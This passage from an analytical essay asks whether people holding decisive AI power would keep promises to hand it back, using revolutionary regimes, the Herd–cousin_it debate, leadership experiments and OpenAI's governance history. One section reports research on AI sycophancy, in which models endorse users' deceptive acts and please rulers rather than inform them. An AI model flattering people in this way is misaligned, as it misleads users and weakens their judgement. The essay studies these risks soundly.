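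The main objection to calling party officials a class is that an official could not sell his position or leave it to his children, and lost nearly everything if the party dismissed him. For similar reasons, Trotsky, writing in exile in 1936, had called the Soviet bureaucracy a privileged layer and denied that it was a class. The distinction matters more to Marxists than to people living under the officials. Djilas's account is mixed evidence that power changes individuals. He described comrades who had slept in the forest and then grew used to villas, as we would expect if power had changed them. But younger people may have joined the ruling party for its privileges, and Djilas himself had the same privileges and gave them up.

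### Twenty revolutionary regimes

One country isn't enough to tell whether this is typical. Levitsky and Way searched a list of 355 autocracies since 1900 for regimes that came out of a social revolution, in which a movement from outside the state violently overthrew the old regime, the state collapsed, and the new rulers began to transform society by force. This definition excludes military coups and peaceful changes such as South Africa's in 1994. They also checked 219 autocratic leaders who lasted less than a year, in case they had missed revolutions that failed quickly. In all, they found twenty revolutionary regimes.

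Seventy-one percent of the revolutionary regimes lasted at least thirty years, compared with 19% of other autocracies. If the risk of collapse were constant, it would be about 1% a year for revolutionary regimes and more than 5% for the others. The gap remains after controlling for wealth, growth, oil and type of regime.

Levitsky and Way explain this durability mainly by the violence that followed the revolutions, 17 of which led to civil or foreign war. New rulers usually start weak, and their radical measures provoke enemies at home and abroad. Some regimes lose the resulting war, but those that survive come out with a united leadership, loyal armed forces and police that they built themselves, and no rival organisations left. Where revolutionaries backed away from radical change to avoid a fight, as in Algeria, Bolivia and Guinea-Bissau, the regimes were less stable.

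They also give the best evidence that the leaders were sincere. Attacking landowners, foreign companies and powerful neighbours all at once is a bad way for a weak government to keep power, so they conclude that ideology often drove these attacks. They count Lenin, Mao, Ho Chi Minh, Khomeini and Pol Pot among the unusually ideological leaders. But a leader can believe in a cause without intending to give up power, and Pol Pot's sincerity did not make his rule any better for Cambodians.

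Sorting their twenty regimes by how each one ended shows what became of the promise:

| How the regime ended | Regimes |
|---|---|
| Enemies defeated it in a war | Finland (1918), Hungary (1919), Cambodia (1979), Afghanistan (2001) |
| Its own armed forces overthrew it | Bolivia (1964), Guinea-Bissau (1999) |
| It fell in the collapse of European communism | Yugoslavia (1990), Albania (1991), Russia (1991) |
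| It lost a national election | Nicaragua (1990), Mexico (2000) |
| It was still in power in 2022 | Algeria, Angola, China, Cuba, Eritrea, Iran, Mozambique, Rwanda, Vietnam |

None of the twenty gave up power because its leaders decided that their task was complete. Only four lasted less than ten years, and enemies destroyed all four.

But the list doesn't show how often revolutionaries keep such promises, because Levitsky and Way took their cases from a list of autocracies. Revolutionaries who quickly set up a democracy would not be on it. Levitsky and Way also argue that the kind of revolution they study is incompatible with liberal democracy, because remaking a society against the will of powerful groups takes a great deal of force. The figures are therefore a fair guide to movements that try to transform a country by force, but not to those with smaller aims.

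Levitsky and Way's study also provides evidence against Trotsky's prediction that the process would end with a dictator. There were no purges in Cuba, Mozambique, Nicaragua or Vietnam, and Vietnam's party has mostly had a collective leadership. These revolutions led more consistently to party rule over everyone else than to one man's rule over the party.

### Revolutionaries who accepted limits

The leaders of the American Revolution accepted limits on their power early on, and President John Adams left office after losing the election of 1800. Adams's party had prosecuted newspaper editors who criticised him, and many of the founders owned slaves, who had no say in government. But the revolution left thirteen state governments in place, each with its own legislature and militia, and no single group controlled them all. When a tie in the electoral college gave Adams's party a chance to block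 the winner, Thomas Jefferson, the governors of Pennsylvania and Virginia prepared to call out their militias. Washington's willingness to give up office also helped, but the limits on power did not depend on it.

The Sandinistas of Nicaragua are a harder case, because they are on Levitsky and Way's list. They overthrew the dictator Anastasio Somoza in 1979, and their party controlled the army. In February 1990 they lost an election to Violeta Chamorro by about 41% to 55%, and President Daniel Ortega conceded. Some of the pressure came from outside. The United States had paid for a rebel army that fought the Sandinistas throughout the 1980s, its trade embargo had helped to ruin the economy, and Soviet aid was drying up. A regional peace plan had also committed the government to a free vote with foreign observers, which the Sandinistas expected to win.

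Domestic pressure also mattered. Private companies, the Catholic Church and opposition parties had all survived the revolution, and Chamorro owned the main opposition newspaper. Losing was also bearable for the Sandinistas because Ortega's brother stayed on as head of the army for five years, and Sandinista officials transferred a good deal of state property to themselves and their supporters before leaving office.

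Ortega won back the presidency in 2006. This time he abolished presidential term limits, his forces killed several hundred people during protests in 2018, and in 2021 he jailed the main candidates planning to run against him. In 1990 he had faced rivals, foreign pressure and an army his family still led, but by 2021 he had removed nearly everybody who could have stopped him. He may also have become a worse man over those years.

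Revolutionaries can give up power without outside force, as they did in Portugal. In April 1974 a group of army officers overthrew a dictatorship that had lasted more than four decades. They promised an election within a year and held it on the first anniversary of the coup. Some radical officers wanted to continue the revolution regardless of the result, but more moderate units defeated them in November 1975. The officers who had led the coup gave up their last formal powers in 1982. Foreign governments gave money to the moderate parties, but the decisive pressure came from other Portuguese, including soldiers who disagreed with their colleagues.

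The claim that sincere revolutionaries rarely hand over power without an outside force should therefore be widened to include pressure from people inside the country whom the revolutionaries do not control. In the United States, Nicaragua and Portugal, others had the means to insist on a handover. Russia also had such people at the end of 1917, but the Bolsheviks had removed nearly all of them by the spring of 1921.

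### A promise to hand back AI power

A group that planned to hold AI power briefly would differ from the Bolsheviks in helpful ways. It might not want to abolish anyone's property or religion, which would make it more like the Portuguese officers. If its lead were overwhelming, it might never have to fight the kind of war that hardened the revolutionary regimes. But a group trying to make AI safe for everyone would probably have to stop other governments and companies from building their own AI, and those governments and companies would resent that as much as landowners resent land reform.

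The group would also start with an advantage that revolutionaries spent years fighting for, because obedient AI could replace a loyal army. Its members might be honest when they made the promise, as many revolutionaries probably were, but nobody outside the group could hold them to it.

"Until the danger has passed" is also the sort of condition Marx and Lenin set. It has no date, and the people in power decide whether it has been met. The Bolsheviks could always find another enemy, and some of the enemies were real. With AI, those in power could nearly always cite some remaining danger, such as a rival project or a new weapon. A fixed date would be better, but only if somebody else could enforce it. The Portuguese officers set a date for elections, and when some of them wanted to ignore the result, other units had the weapons to stop them.

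The promise would also have to bind later leaders who never made it. Lenin gave his party the power to expel dissenters, and Stalin inherited that power. Any AI project would replace some of its leaders over several years, and the people who most wanted the job would know how much power came with it. Even founders who were sure of their own intentions would have to consider who might be in charge when the promised date arrived.

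## Whether secure power and an AI adviser would corrupt less

A group that promised to hand back AI power might keep it instead. Seth Herd, who writes about AI safety, argued in 2026 that this could turn out better than most people expect, because secure power, meaning power its holder has no reason to fear losing, might improve the person who held it. No ruler has ever been quite that secure, and Herd thinks this explains much of their bad record.

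He made the case in a written debate with someone who uses the name cousin_it. They exchanged private drafts about ten times over a month, each revising to answer the other, and published while they still disagreed. Both would prefer that nobody build a superintelligence that obeys particular people. They disagree about how dangerous one person with such an AI would be, and whether giving such AI to many people would be worse.

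### Herd's argument

Herd's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Most people wish others well on balance, even if they put themselves first.
2. People's behaviour depends heavily on their circumstances. Past rulers did terrible things mostly because they had rivals, feared for their lives, competed for scarce resources or did not know what was going on.
3. A loyal superintelligence would remove these pressures. It would keep its owner safe, make almost anything he wanted and answer his questions truthfully.
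4. Circumstances shape character as well as behaviour, so someone who was safe and well informed for decades would tend to become a better person.
5. So although competition for power corrupts, secure power "probably purifies".

He uses the circumstance hypothesis to explain the past, and a reversed version of the change hypothesis to predict the future.

The ruler would not have to be especially good to be generous, because generosity would cost almost nothing. A Russian noble who freed his serfs would have made himself poorer, but the owner of an obedient superintelligence could make everyone rich just by asking. Herd puts the probability of good or very good outcomes at 90–99%.

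Herd gives the remaining 1–10% to the chance that the person who gained control would be truly horrible, meaning extremely sadistic or extremely lacking in empathy. He thinks that fewer than 1% of people feel more cruelty than kindness towards most others, but that such people are more common in positions of power. If they made up 1% of people and were four times as likely as anyone else to win, they would be about 4% of winners. Nobody has measured either number, and Herd says he is very uncertain. Even a 4% chance of a cruel ruler would be alarming if the winner ruled permanently.

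He accepts this risk because he thinks wide distribution would be worse. If millions of people owned AI that could invent weapons and build still better AI, some of them would want to do great harm. Defence would have to beat attack for every kind of weapon, and one failure might be enough for them to succeed. Preventing such harm would take surveillance of everybody, and whoever ran the surveillance would have the concentrated power that distribution was supposed to avoid.

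Some theory supports this worry. *The Instability of Power Sharing* models two players who agree to divide power, but either may try to eliminate the other and take everything. In these models, conditions that would make one player prefer peace always give the other a reason to attack. Real nuclear-armed rivals have avoided that outcome for decades because each could expect to be destroyed in return, so a great deal depends on whether a surprise attack with AI could prevent retaliation.

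Herd would prefer a slowdown, or no superintelligence until people understand more. His case for concentration applies only to AI that could take over the world or invent weapons able to threaten everybody, and he is content for weaker systems to spread. He thinks a small group would be safer than one person, because a single terrible member would not have full control, and a group directed by the public would be better still. He says he would be undecided between concentration and wide distribution if he were not worried that some of the many projects would build AI that nobody could control.

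### cousin_it's reply

According to cousin_it, subjects have usually fared worse when power over them was more absolute and less accountable. His main example is Leopold II of Belgium, who treated Belgians well and the Congolese horribly during the same years. Herd can answer that Leopold needed people to collect rubber, and a ruler with a superintelligence would not. But cousin_it thinks people a ruler doesn't need aren't safe either. The early United States had little need of Native Americans' labour, and it drove them off their land. Even a ruler with enough land and wealth to have no reason to rob anybody might prefer other company, and could neglect the existing population or create new beings to replace it.

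A well-meaning ruler might also force his ideals on people. cousin_it cites conversion therapy for gay people and the Soviet project of creating a new kind of man. He doubts that a wise AI would talk the ruler out of it, because rulers have always wanted yes-men and would refuse to install an adviser that second-guessed them.

In favour of distributing AI widely, cousin_it argues that defences improve along with weapons, so one person's AI could cure a virus that another's had designed. He also points out that the famines that had killed millions in British India stopped after independence. But independence gave Indians elections and a freer press, which the economist Amartya Sen credited with preventing famine. It did not give every Indian a weapon, so it is better evidence for accountable government than for distributing AI widely.

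Another reader argued that moral progress often comes from hardship that nobody chooses, so comfort would lead to complacency. He asked what would become of a three-year-old whose every wish an AI granted and who faced difficulty only on request. A different reader pointed out that many people are already physically safe and still worry about what others think of them, so a ruler might reshape the culture to keep his subjects' good opinion. Herd agreed that this was a real concern but replied that wanting approval is much milder than fearing torture. He added that treating people well is the easiest way to get approval, although the ruler could also have his AI make everyone admire him.

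### How kind people are when kindness is cheap

Economists have tested Herd's starting point with the dictator game, in which one player receives some money and decides how much, if any, to give to a stranger who can do nothing in return. In 2011 Christoph Engel combined the results of more than a hundred such experiments. On average, players gave away about 28% of the money, and about 36% of them gave nothing.

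Nearly two-thirds of these players gave up money they could safely have kept, which is decent evidence that most people have some goodwill. But John List showed in 2007 that far fewer people gave anything when they could also take a little from the stranger. Some of the generosity in the standard game therefore seems to come from players' sense of what they are expected to do. In the Swiss experiments, too, most leaders who gained power took more than they had said was right.

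These players lost a coin for every coin they gave away, whereas Herd's ruler would give up almost nothing by sharing. The nearest real example is probably very rich people. By *Forbes*'s count, most of the 400 richest Americans have given away less than 5% of their wealth, though that leaves out money held in their foundations. cousin_it makes a similar point about homelessness, which rich countries could easily reduce and don't. Herd can reply that even 1% of what a superintelligence could produce would be far more than everyone has now, but that helps others only if the ruler decides to share it. The evidence suggests that many decent people do little for strangers even when they could easily afford to do more, so a ruler may not share even when it means giving up almost nothing.

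### Cruelty without a practical motive

Herd writes that every historical example he has come across involved suffering inflicted mainly for practical reasons, and that bad information caused most of the deaths under dictators. His example is the party chief of the Soviet region of Ryazan, who promised Khrushchev three times the usual meat. The region slaughtered so many animals that it crippled production in later years, and the party chief killed himself.

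The Great Leap Forward partly fits this account, although Mao punished the minister who told him the truth. The Holocaust does not fit it. Germany used trains and guards to murder Jews, including potential workers, in the middle of a war that it was losing. Hitler believed that Jews threatened Germany, so one could attribute the murders to fear or ignorance, but the threat was imaginary and many people could have told him so. A superintelligence could refute such a belief, but that would help only if the ruler wanted to hear the refutation.

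Stalin's purges fit Herd's explanation better, because he had rivals and feared war. He might have killed fewer people if his enemies had been gone for good. But he knew what he was doing, since he personally signed lists condemning tens of thousands of people by name. Herd is probably right that fear, scarcity and ignorance explain a large share of the deaths that past rulers caused. The rest came from beliefs and hatreds that a ruler could still hold when perfectly safe.

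### Experiments on secure and insecure leaders

The best evidence for Herd comes from psychologists who varied whether leaders could lose their position. *The essential tension between leadership and power* (Maner and Mead, 2010) reports five experiments on whether leaders would harm their own group to protect themselves. *Dominance and Prestige* (Maner and Case, 2016) describes the method. Leaders directed a group task, evaluated the other members and decided how to pay them. Some learned that their role was fixed, while others learned that the experimenters might reassign roles based on everyone's performance. In a third set of groups, all members had equal authority.

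In one experiment, leaders heard, seemingly by chance, that one member was especially good at the puzzle their group had to build. Leaders who wanted the group to succeed would have made that person the builder or director, but insecure leaders with a strong desire for authority made them the timekeeper. In another experiment, such leaders sent the skilled person home and kept someone inept, and in a third they withheld most of the best clues from their own group.

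Leaders in secure roles did none of this, even when they liked authority just as much. Insecure leaders with little desire for authority also behaved well. Maner and Case conclude that unstable power may corrupt more than absolute power, which is very close to Herd's view.

Other researchers have found the same pattern in different settings. *On keeping your enemies close* reports three experiments in which authority-loving leaders sought to stay near a group member who threatened their power, but only when they could lose that power. *Antecedents of leaders' power sharing* (Feenstra, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) found across five studies that leaders in unstable positions shared less power, apparently because they distrusted their subordinates. The effect was stronger towards senior subordinates, who would be the most likely to replace them. *Macht en leiderschap* (Feenstra, Stoker and Walter,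 2022) adds that insecure leaders feel more stress. According to Rice Business, managers who felt secure did not show the suspicion that insecure ones did.

In *Fear, Power, and Abuse*, Wisse and Rus describe an experiment and a survey of hundreds of business leaders and their teams. Leaders who feared losing power were more likely to ridicule and intimidate their staff, especially if they scored high on Machiavellianism. As a political example, Wisse and Rus give Yoon Suk Yeol, the South Korean president who declared martial law in December 2024 while facing scandals and falling popularity.

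These findings are consistent enough to take seriously, though several come from the same few research groups, and the experiments involved brief tasks and small rewards. They also support a narrower claim than Herd's. The secure leaders had no reason to hurt their group, because they lost nothing when it performed well. The studies show that security removes one motive for bad behaviour, but not what secure leaders do when they could gain something at other people's expense.

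Bendahan and Giurge tested whether secure power corrupts less, although neither set out to study security. Their leaders were completely secure because followers could not retaliate, yet many still took extra money at their followers' expense. These leaders were not acting out of fear, so security did not stop them.

Some evidence even suggests that insecurity can improve leaders' behaviour. Overbeck and Park (2001) cite a 1982 study by Ng in which people with power favoured their own side when handing out rewards, but favoured the other side once their power became less secure. People who may soon be under another group's power have a reason to treat that group well.

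Paine (2024) explains in *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing* that, in most theories of why autocrats share power, rulers make lasting concessions because they face a threat of revolt. Lord Grey, the prime minister who widened the British franchise in 1832, told Parliament that he wanted to prevent the need for revolution. A perfectly secure ruler would have no such reason to concede anything. Bhutan's fourth king gave up power without a revolt, but few other rulers have.

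Maner and Mead also found that insecure leaders stopped sabotaging their own members when their group was competing against a rival group. This complicates Herd's case, because a ruler with a decisive advantage would be free of both the internal rivalry that made leaders worse and the outside rivalry that made them put their group first.

The evidence so far suggests that secure power would make purges, paranoia and the sidelining of talented people less likely. That evidence is moderately strong for managers and students, and the effect is plausible for dictators. The same evidence only weakly supports the idea that a secure ruler would stop taking things he wanted, and these experiments provide no evidence that he would become kinder.

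### Masters of slaves and serfs

Secure domination over a few people has been very common. The law gave slaveholders and serf owners power that their victims could almost never challenge. In 1829 a North Carolina judge overturned the conviction of a man who had shot an enslaved woman, writing that a master's power "must be absolute".

Herd, who says he learned about late Russian serfdom entirely by asking two AI models, concludes that nobles were mostly selfish and seldom sadistic, and that some of the worst abuse happened when they were close to financial ruin. Historians would probably agree that most masters cared more about income than about causing pain, but getting that income took a lot of violence. The historian Steven Hoch found that on one large estate in the 1820s, overseers flogged most of the adult men at least once within about two years. The owners were rich, and the serfs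 ate well by the standards of the time.

Some masters were cruel without any economic motive. Darya Saltykova, a wealthy widow near Moscow, tortured and killed serfs who were her valuable property. Officials ignored complaints about her for years, until two serfs got a petition to Catherine the Great. In 1768 a court found her guilty of 38 deaths. She was an extreme case, and other nobles regarded her with horror, but the rarity of people like her is less comforting when there is only one ruler and no higher authority to appeal to.

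More ordinary abuses also had motives other than money. James Henry Hammond, a governor of South Carolina, sexually exploited an enslaved woman and later her daughter, and in 1856 he wrote to his son asking him to keep them and their children in the family. He was rich and respected, and he seems to have thought himself a kind master. Herd accepts that sexual exploitation of serfs was probably common. Wealth and safety don't obviously remove the sexual motive, although Herd argues that anyone who isn't very sadistic would rather have partners who like them.

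Accounts of slavery also include one of the few descriptions of what happened to someone who had not sought power. Frederick Douglass was a child when his owners sent him to live with Sophia Auld in Baltimore. She had earned her living as a weaver and had never had a slave under her control. He found her kind, and she began teaching him to read. Her husband told her to stop, saying it was illegal and unsafe and would make the boy unfit to be a slave. Douglass wrote that she became harsher than her husband, and blamed "the fatal poison of irresponsible power".

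Selection is a poor explanation for the change in her, because she neither chose nor won her position. But her husband had given her an order and a reason for fear, and the laws and habits of a slave city supported him, so her circumstances may explain the change as well as power does. Thomas Jefferson, who owned several hundred people during his life, thought the damage was general. He wrote in his *Notes on the State of Virginia* that children learned tyranny by watching their parents, and that only a "prodigy" could keep his morals in such conditions. His testimony is unusually credible because he was describing his own class, but he also had no comparison group.

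Slaveholders feared revolts, escapes and debt, and they depended on the people they abused, so we can't learn from slavery how a ruler without those fears or that dependence would behave. But slavery does show that people who were fairly safe from those beneath them, often comfortable and in many cases ordinary, kept up a brutal system for generations and persuaded themselves that it was right. I think this counts against the idea that safety and comfort reliably improve people. The evidence is extensive, but it can't separate the effects of power from those of profit, racism and custom.

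### Rulers who need nobody

Even masters needed labour, and Olson's comparison of rulers to bandits relies on a similar dependence. He noted that although the Chinese warlord Feng Yuxiang taxed his subjects heavily in the 1920s, many of them seemed to prefer him to the roving bandits he suppressed.

Suppose a village produces 100 coins a year if nobody robs it, and 1 coin less for each percentage point that its people expect to lose. A bandit who turns up without warning and takes everything gets 100 coins once. One who settles down and takes half gets 25 coins every year, because the villagers then produce only 50. In symbols, he takes

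revenue = 100 × *t* × (1 − *t*)

where *t* is the share he takes, and this is largest when *t* is one half. He also has a reason to build roads. Since he collects half of any extra output, a coin spent on a road pays off for him if it makes the village more than two coins richer.

If machines produced a million coins a year for the same bandit, the village's 25 would be worth almost nothing to him. He would have little reason to squeeze the villagers, as Herd argues, but also little reason to build them a road, as cousin_it argues. If the village stood on land where more machines could earn 30 coins, he would profit from removing it. Scottish landlords likewise evicted thousands of Highland tenants in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries because sheep paid better.

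Political scientists apply similar reasoning to supporters. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2001) distinguish a ruler's winning coalition, the people whose support keeps him in power, from the selectorate, everyone who could join that coalition. The selectorate includes nearly every adult in a democracy but very few people in a military junta. (Besley and Kudamatsu used "selectorate" more narrowly, for insiders who could remove the ruler.)

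The size of a ruler's coalition determines whether it is cheaper to please its members with public services or with private favours. Imagine a ruler who has a million coins to spend, either on gifts to his supporters or on a water system that is worth 100 coins to each person in the country. If he needs 1,000 supporters, he can give each of them 1,000 coins, so they prefer the gifts. If he needs more than 10,000, they prefer the water, because each gift would be worth less than 100 coins.

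Bueno de Mesquita, in *Dateline Congo*, explains Leopold II's conduct by how many people's support he needed. As a constitutional monarch in Belgium, he needed many people's support, and he backed progressive policies. In the Congo, which he ruled as his private possession from 1885 to 1908, he needed only a few men who could extract rubber and ivory. His agents there took hostages, burned villages and cut off hands to enforce rubber quotas. Millions of people may have died, but estimates vary greatly because nobody had taken a census.

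The case is valuable because Leopold ruled Belgium and the Congo differently at the same time. The difference can't be simply that he was a better person at one time than at another, and change in office is a poor explanation. But the two countries differed in more than their people's power over him. He never visited the Congo, and racism made it easier for Europeans to ignore what happened there. *Leopold II and the selectorate* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2007) offers an alternative to a racial explanation, but one king and two countries can't show which factor mattered more. Public campaigns abroad eventually forced Leopold to hand the colony to the Belgian state. The worst of the rubber terror ended, though forced labour continued.

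A ruler with an obedient superintelligence would need nobody in his winning coalition. This kind of theory assumes that rulers govern well or badly according to whom they need to please, so it makes no prediction about his policies. They would depend on what he happened to want.

Oil states are the closest modern comparison, because their rulers can live on oil money without taxing anyone. Researchers still disagree about whether oil makes governments more authoritarian. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and reported in 2011 that becoming more dependent on oil did not make them more authoritarian. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied that the damage began only in the 1970s, when governments took control of the oil from foreign companies. If they are right, the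 effect depends on who receives the oil money.

Brazil provides a cleaner test on a small scale. The federal government gives towns more money once their population passes certain thresholds, so towns just above a threshold are otherwise much like those just below. Fernanda Brollo and colleagues found in 2013 that the extra money led to more corruption and attracted less educated candidates for mayor.

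Rulers use oil money in very different ways. Equatorial Guinea became one of the richest countries in Africa on paper after it found oil in the 1990s, but most of its people stayed poor while the president's family bought mansions abroad. Kuwait gives its citizens free health care, subsidised housing and government jobs. This partly supports Herd, because the ruling family doesn't need most of those citizens' labour. But it does need their acceptance, and the foreign workers who make up most of the population have far fewer rights. Leopold also treated people better when they could cause him trouble.

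Saparmurat Niyazov, who ruled Turkmenistan until he died in 2006, is closer to the ruler Herd describes. He had plenty of gas money and no legal opposition. Some of what he did was silly and mostly harmless, such as renaming the months, one of them after himself, and putting up a gold statue of himself that turned to face the sun. But he also dismissed about 15,000 health workers and reportedly ordered most hospitals outside the capital to close. His subjects applauded him however he treated them, which is a problem for Herd's view that a ruler who wanted approval would earn it. Niyazov did fear for his position, especially after an alleged assassination attempt in 2002, so greater security might have improved him a little.

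A ruler who no longer needed other people would probably be less likely to force them to work or plunder them, and more likely to neglect or remove them. I think the second effect is larger, because a ruler who still needed people would at least have to keep them alive. The evidence is moderate. Studies of money that rulers don't have to earn mostly link it to worse government, but none of them involved a ruler who needed no one.

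### Whether the adviser would tell the truth

Much of Herd's optimism depends on the ruler having an honest adviser. He expects that a superintelligence would not flatter its owner by accident, because a machine that couldn't distinguish truth from pleasing falsehood would not be very intelligent. So a ruler who wanted flattery would have to ask for it, and would remember having asked. Herd also thinks deliberate self-deception would look like weakness to the kind of person who seizes control.

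Researchers have tested current AI models for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what pleases them instead of what is true. Myra Cheng and colleagues compared 11 models with human advisers in a study released as a preprint in October 2025 and published in *Science* the following year. When people described something they had done, the models endorsed it about 50% more often than humans did, even when the descriptions mentioned deceiving or manipulating somebody.

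In experiments with more than 1,600 people, talking to a flattering AI model made participants more certain that they were right in a personal quarrel and less willing to repair it. They also rated the flattering answers as better, trusted that model more and were more willing to use it again. If a flattering AI adviser affected a ruler in the same way, he would become less willing to admit mistakes and would think more highly of the adviser.

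The most troubling finding for Herd comes from Steve Rathje and colleagues, also in 2025. In three experiments with more than 3,000 people discussing political topics, participants preferred chatbots that agreed with them. Brief conversations with these chatbots made participants' views more extreme and raised their ratings of themselves on qualities such as intelligence. Participants also judged the agreeable chatbots to be unbiased and the disagreeable ones to be biased. So a ruler could compare two advisers, sincerely conclude that the one that agreed with him was more objective, and keep it, without giving an order he would later be ashamed of.

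AI companies have made this kind of mistake without a tyrant being involved. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that praised users so absurdly that the company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI explained that it had given more weight to users' thumbs-up ratings, and that users in early tests had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

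Better technology may solve part of the problem. In BrokenMath, a 2025 test that asked models to prove subtly false mathematical statements, the best performer, GPT-5, went along with the false statement 29% of the time. Models have improved greatly at mathematics since then, and a superintelligence would presumably notice every such error. But noticing that a theorem is false is different from telling a ruler that he has treated his subjects badly, when he can replace whoever tells him. Herd partly concedes this in a note, where he expects some rulers to ask for a sycophantic AI because people tend to avoid those who raise painful questions.

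An adviser could still do some good if nobody could alter it. *A matter of focus* (Scholl, Sassenberg and colleagues, 2016) found in three experiments that people felt more responsible after receiving power if they had first focused on another person instead of themselves. An AI could keep directing its owner's attention to the people his decisions affected. This is a small result about feelings of responsibility, and it's unclear whether the effect would last more than an hour, let alone for a ruler's whole time in power.

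One commenter on the debate pointed out that the adviser's own outlook would also matter. Its designers might have trained it to nudge people towards consistency and concern for strangers, but an equally persuasive adviser could lead the same ruler to Confucianism, Scientology or an ideology no one has thought of yet. The ruler's values after a century would then depend less on his good heart than on choices the adviser's training team made before he took power.

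A truthful adviser would probably make a well-meaning ruler less likely to cause disasters by mistake, because the ruler would know, for example, how large the harvest really was. It is more doubtful that the ruler would keep such an adviser. There is fairly strong evidence that ordinary people prefer flattery and mistake it for fairness. There is no direct evidence about rulers, but the courts of past dictators give little reason to think that rulers like criticism more than other people do.

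### A ruler who never dies

An AI that could cure ageing might allow a ruler to live for centuries, and Herd doubts that anyone could hold a grudge that long. People do change more than they expect. In a 2013 study of more than 19,000 people, Jordi Quoidbach and colleagues found that adults of all ages reported having changed a good deal over the previous decade but predicted much less change over the next. People also tend to become somewhat kinder and more responsible as they get older.

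But they do this while raising children, keeping jobs and losing arguments, all of which a ruler could avoid. Past rulers had much shorter reigns, and Treisman found that time in office seems to have made them less willing to reform. Ill health and enemies may explain some of that reluctance. A ruler who stayed healthy and had no enemies would escape the decline of old age, and would have no final years in which to grab what he could, as the Brazilian mayors did in their last terms.

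Having more time doesn't guarantee that the ruler ends up wiser, though, as the commenter who imagined the three-year-old also argued. Suppose that each year there is a small chance *a* that the ruler asks for the kind of reflection that would make him better, and a small chance *b* that he does something which closes off that possibility, such as altering his own mind to be content. If neither chance changes, the probability that he eventually improves is about

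*a* / (*a* + *b*)

If both are 1% a year, the probability is one half. If the second is 3%, the probability falls to a quarter. Waiting a thousand years instead of a hundred makes it more certain that one of the two has happened, but not more likely that it was the good one. Herd gives reasons to think *a* is larger than *b*, mainly that people dislike giving up their freedom to change their minds. Nobody has any data on *b*, because no ruler has been able to rewrite his own mind.

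Death has also been useful because it removed rulers such as Mao without anyone needing the strength to overthrow them. An ageless ruler would spare his subjects the violence that often follows a dictator's death and the risk that a worse man would inherit his machines, but they would lose the only check that no past tyrant could abolish.

It is hard to know whether an unlimited lifespan would make a ruler worse. The growth studies can't separate a ruler's character from his age or luck, and no one has ruled long enough to test Herd's prediction. The effect on his subjects is clearer, because if he became corrupt after two hundred years, they could no longer count on his death to end his rule.

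## How AI companies have kept promises to restrain themselves

No company has ever had a decisive advantage in AI, so there is no record of how one would use it. But OpenAI and Anthropic have made public promises about power and caution since their early days, and outsiders can check whether the companies kept them. Their leaders are among the few people who might one day hold such an advantage, so their conduct is more direct evidence than the careers of kings and mayors.

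AI companies' record of keeping promises is also weak evidence of how they would use unchecked power. Competition may have forced a company to break a promise, and a company that keeps one may only be protecting its position, like the Brazilian mayors who still had an election to win. A company with a decisive advantage would no longer be forced by competition to break its promises, but it would also have much less reason to keep them.

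### The founders' fear of one person in control

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is better than people at most work. Two years later they decided that AGI would cost billions of dollars and that they needed a for-profit company to raise the money. OpenAI (2024) says that Musk then demanded most of the shares, absolute control and the job of chief executive. This is one side's account of a bitter quarrel, but emails from the time support the main part of it.

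ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reports that in September 2017 two other co-founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, warned Musk that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them he did not want that control, but their message, published in Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, says they worried he would choose to keep it "despite current intent to the contrary". Musk had also argued that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed, because the company would matter far more than any individual once it was on track to build AGI.

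Sutskever and Brockman therefore doubted that good intentions would survive power, or that needing helpers would restrain whoever held it. According to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, they also told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement, and asked whether AGI was really his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals.

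OpenAI turned down Musk's terms even though, by its own account, he had withheld funding during the talks. But the people who objected stood to gain more control if Musk had less. Musk's lawyers later quoted Brockman's 2017 diary to argue that Musk's co-founders secretly had other plans. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* disputes that reading.

In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to use any influence over AGI for everyone's benefit and to avoid uses that would "unduly concentrate power". It also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project with similar values that came close to building AGI first. But OpenAI itself decides whether a project qualifies, and it has not publicly said that one does.

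### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

The nonprofit's board was the closest thing to a means of enforcing the Charter. When OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, it capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the earliest investors, and put the nonprofit's directors in charge of the whole organisation. The directors had a duty to the mission, and investors had no vote on who ran the company.

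On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors, including Sutskever, dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them but giving few details. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Sutskever signed it too. Within five days Altman had a deal to return, and three of the four directors who had removed him had lost their seats. A law firm hired by the board later concluded that the dismissal came from a breakdown in trust, not from worries about safety, and that Altman's conduct had not required it.

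This episode shows that the legal authority to remove a leader can become useless within a week if the people the organisation depends on side with the leader. Many of those people also had money at stake, because a sale of employee shares was coming. The episode does not prove that Altman would abuse unchecked power, or that the board was right.

Threatening to leave was very effective in 2023 because hundreds of people did it together and nobody could replace them. But in the 2017 emails, Sutskever and Brockman had predicted that this threat would lose its force near AGI. If AI did most of the research, whoever controlled the AI could ignore both the staff and the board.

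### OpenAI's restructuring and Musk's lawsuit

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control over the business. It dropped that part of the plan five months later, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities. In October 2025 it completed a restructuring that removed the cap on investors' returns. Under the new structure, the nonprofit holds about 26% of the for-profit company and appoints its directors.

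OpenAI thus gave up one promise and kept a more important one. It probably kept the second largely because officials could have challenged the change in court, much as revolutionaries tended to hand over power only where somebody else could insist on it. The nonprofit's control may also be weaker than it sounds, since the two boards had mostly the same members when the new structure took effect.

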